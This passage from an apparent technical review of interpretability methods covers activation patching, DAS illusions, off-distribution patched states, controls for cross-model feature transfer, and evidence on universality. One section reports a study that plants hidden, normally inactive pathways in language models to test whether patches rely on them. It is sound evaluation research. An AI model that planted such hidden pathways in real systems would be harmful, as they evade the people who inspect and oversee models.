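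Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a probable case in GPT-2 small, on a task like Sutter and colleagues' in which the model must name the person who receives something. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had considered unimportant for this task. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the direction, strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 47% to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 141% to 128% (above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average).

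Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the test and the evidence. They apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. Removing the part of this direction that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, they calculate that patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

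However, they don't rescale the remainder to length 1, which a patch along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because this network's output depends on a single direction and any patch along it transfers the whole answer. The copying network is too simple for the test to distinguish the two directions, so the argument has to be settled on real models.

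The objection by Wu and colleagues is stronger there. The suspicious direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own DAS searches have reached around 85% on another task. They consider 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts half of the preference is still important. Neither argument explains why one direction has a large effect when the whole layer has almost none. A researcher who finds a promising direction in the recipient can compare its effect with that of the whole layer, using the recipient's own states.

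### States the recipient never produces

Patching often pushes activations outside a network's normal range, even within a single model. Grant, Han and colleagues give a simple geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose all of a network's normal states lie within a circle of radius r. If a patch takes the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that the same can happen with almost any shape. They also measured such shifts in three common methods, including DAS and reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder.

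An unusual state is harmless if it differs from normal states only in ways that the later layers ignore. To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that labels a state A if any of three hidden units is active, and B otherwise. The first two units respond to real A states, and the third is inactive on every normal input. They then added the average difference between A and B states to two B states, and both labels changed to A, as predicted. In one case the first unit became active, as it does for some real A states. In the other, only the third unit did. The labels alone don't distinguish these cases, but the second shows nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

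A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gave the answer A until another input rose above 0.75, when the answer changed to a third label, C. Without the patch, that input would have had to exceed 1 to produce C. Testing a patch on only one kind of prompt could miss such side effects.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether the harmful cases can be caught by measuring how far a patched state lies from normal ones. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't change normal behaviour. Switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks: choosing between "he" and "she", and making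 a verb agree with its subject.

Distance from the nearest normal state was a poor guide to which successes were genuine. On the pronoun task, it ranked a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, compared with 50% for random guessing. The wrong-route successes were often closer to normal states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route may take a larger one.

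A detector based on later layers worked better. It runs the patched model again but keeps each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the patch probably relied on abnormal activity. The detector ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, it ranked them correctly only 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models. Versions that also checked combinations did better on some models and tasks but not on others.

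Learned patches were especially likely to use the hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with easily detectable pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. Task-loss matching may have the same weakness, because it also adjusts a patch until the output is right.

The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of the successes of standard patches appeared to depend on abnormal activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 32% of DAS's successes on verbs looked suspicious when it had to avoid both the direction it originally found and the main direction of variation. But the detector would have missed nearly all pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range, and it examined only MLP neurons at the last token. Liu and Chen also tested only patches within one model, so the low rate may not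 apply to a state that an imperfect map transfers from another network. The same detector would work there, because it needs only the recipient's normal runs.

### Rival explanations and controls

Each control deals with only some of the alternatives, and most have a blind spot.

| Rival explanation | Control | What a shared feature predicts | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor supplies a finished answer | Give the two models different prompts | An answer that combines the donor's value with the recipient's prompt | Intermediate values that are hard to name in advance |
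| The map does the computation | Use an untrained model, and test on held-out concepts | Failure with the untrained model, success on the new concepts | A trained donor may offer clusters that an untrained one lacks |
| Any disturbance has the effect | Patch in random vectors of the same length | A much smaller effect | A random vector may be less disruptive than a mapped one |
| The patch supplies only a topic or format | Patch in a mapped state from another prompt | A smaller effect than with the right prompt | The other prompt may have the same answer |
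| The patch opens a path that the recipient never uses | Keep later neurons within their normal range | The effect remains | Abnormal combinations of normal values |
| The recipient can't handle a patch at this location | Patch in its own state, unchanged and through a map fitted in the same way | No change in output | Errors that occur only between models |
| One state simply contains more information | Transfer in both directions | Success both ways | Equally accurate states that make different errors |

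Running the controls together matters because a result can pass one for the wrong reason. For example, a map that triggers a hidden pathway could beat random vectors easily and also work on new concepts.

### When a transfer fails

A failed transfer is just as ambiguous. The recipient may lack the feature, but the map between the two models may also be poor, the patch may be at the wrong layer, or the recipient may be too weak at the task to show any benefit, as in Zhang and Xin's Pythia experiment.

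Some transfers fail even when the donor and the recipient are the same model. In Liu and Chen's experiments, patches at the subject of the sentence rarely changed Qwen2.5-7B's choice of pronoun. A failed transfer from another model at that position would therefore not show whether the two models share a feature for gender. Patching one component can also have no effect because two need to be patched together, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example.

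An abnormal state can even reverse a component's apparent role. Zhang and Nanda describe an attention head in GPT-2 small that helps with the naming task by detecting a repeated name. The head normally attends to the earlier name, but when they corrupted the prompt with random noise, it largely stopped doing so and appeared to make performance worse. A cross-model patch could similarly mislead if errors in the map disrupt the components that would have used the feature.

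Positive controls make a failed transfer more informative. Patching in the recipient's own version of the feature should work at the chosen layer, and the same map should transfer other features there. If both controls pass and one feature still fails across several kinds of map and several layers, the recipient probably has no equivalent in a form those maps can produce. It might still represent the property nonlinearly or spread it over several layers.

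### From one feature to universality

Even a perfect transfer of one feature is only weak evidence for universality. The strong form of universality is false if it covers all models, since a network trained only on English would not be expected to learn the features of Finnish grammar. It is more plausible for models trained on the same material. Testing the weak form requires a list of features chosen in advance, because researchers tend to test features that they already know how to find and steer. Results should also include the number of attempts, since even ten successes are little evidence without it.

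Equal information about the input is not enough to show that two models have the same features, because features also depend on how the information is arranged and used. One could try to avoid lists by testing whether two states contain the same information about the input. Almudévar and Ortega show that if they do, the states are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. But two networks that discard nothing would pass this test even if neither had been trained.

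The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect networks to share many features. Murphy and Brostow describe it as the claim that larger networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The hypothesis goes further than universality because it also predicts that convergence increases as networks grow, and it attributes this convergence to the world itself.

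Murphy and Brostow found some support for shared features using word directions, which measure how changes to a model's state affect its output. They compared 207 pairs of language models from different families. Average similarity rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in the late ones, compared with almost zero when the words were shuffled. Late-layer similarity was still 0.72 after they removed whatever simple word co-occurrence statistics could explain, so the agreement isn't just due to which words appear together.

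The trend with scale is less clear. Similarity increased with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, but it declined with scale for vision models that learn without labels or text. Vision models trained to match images with captions showed agreement with language models, but this disappeared when Murphy and Brostow removed what the accompanying text model could explain. The activations of these vision models do resemble those of language models, so the hypothesis may describe what models represent better than how they use it.

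### Common origins

Transfers can succeed because two models share training data, a tokenizer or a common parent model. The shared features are still real, but these causes affect how likely another model is to have them. A successful transfer between Llama and its fine-tuned version mostly shows that fine-tuning preserved features Llama already had. Pythia models with different random initializations have no common starting weights, but they are trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Successful transfers between them show that the starting weights don't matter much. They don't show whether the shared features come from the world or from that particular training data.

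The transfers between the monolingual Goldfish models are a better test because shared vocabulary can't explain most of their success. However, the models have the same architecture, and their training data may cover many of the same subjects.

Language models and image classifiers used in transfers seem to share no training text, but the classifiers may still have learned distinctions that already exist in language, because people chose their 1,000 categories and those categories correspond to words. This would also explain why vision models trained without labels don't agree with language models in the same way. Murphy and Brostow instead attribute that difference to the lack of a meaningful output. Training classifiers on categories that don't follow ordinary words would help separate the two explanations.

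Shared origins currently explain many of the transfers about as well as convergence does. Convergence would clearly be the better explanation if the same features transferred between models with separate data, tokenizers and architectures, and transferred more reliably as the models grew. Most experiments change only one or two of these factors, and few follow the same feature across many model sizes.

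### Comparing two models

A comparison that takes these problems into account could go as follows:

1. Choose a list of features and predict the exact output that each transfer should produce. Check that each feature affects behaviour in both models separately.
2. For related models, try a raw copy first and report the scores of both originals and both hybrids. The four-cell test can show whether their early and late layers depend on each other. For independently trained models, fit a rotation and an affine map by direct matching on general text.
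3. Test the maps on new passages and new concepts, using prompts on which the donor's answer differs from the predicted one.
4. Repeat the patch with random vectors, states from other prompts and an untrained model. Match the random vectors for length or for their side effects on unrelated text.
5. Keep the recipient's later neurons in their normal range and see whether the effect remains.
6. Reverse the donor and the recipient, and report the weaker direction for each feature.

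The result is a list of which features transfer both ways, one way or not at all, which is more useful than a single similarity score. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of result supports.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| High CKA | The models arrange the sampled inputs in similar ways |
| A task-trained stitch works in one direction | The donor's state contains what the recipient needs for this task, in a form the map can extract |
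| A directly matched patch works on new concepts and beats random and shuffled states | The recipient can read this property from the donor's state |
| The patch also gives the predicted combined answer, and the effect survives with later neurons in range | The recipient probably uses the donor's value in its normal computation |
| All of this holds in both directions, and the feature affects each model's own behaviour | The models share this feature on the kinds of input tested |
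| Most features on a list chosen in advance pass, across models with separate data and architectures | The weak form of universality holds for those features and models |
| A transfer fails without positive controls | This patch failed, for unknown reasons |
| A transfer fails although the recipient's own version works and the map transfers other features | The recipient has no equivalent that these maps can reach at the layers tested |
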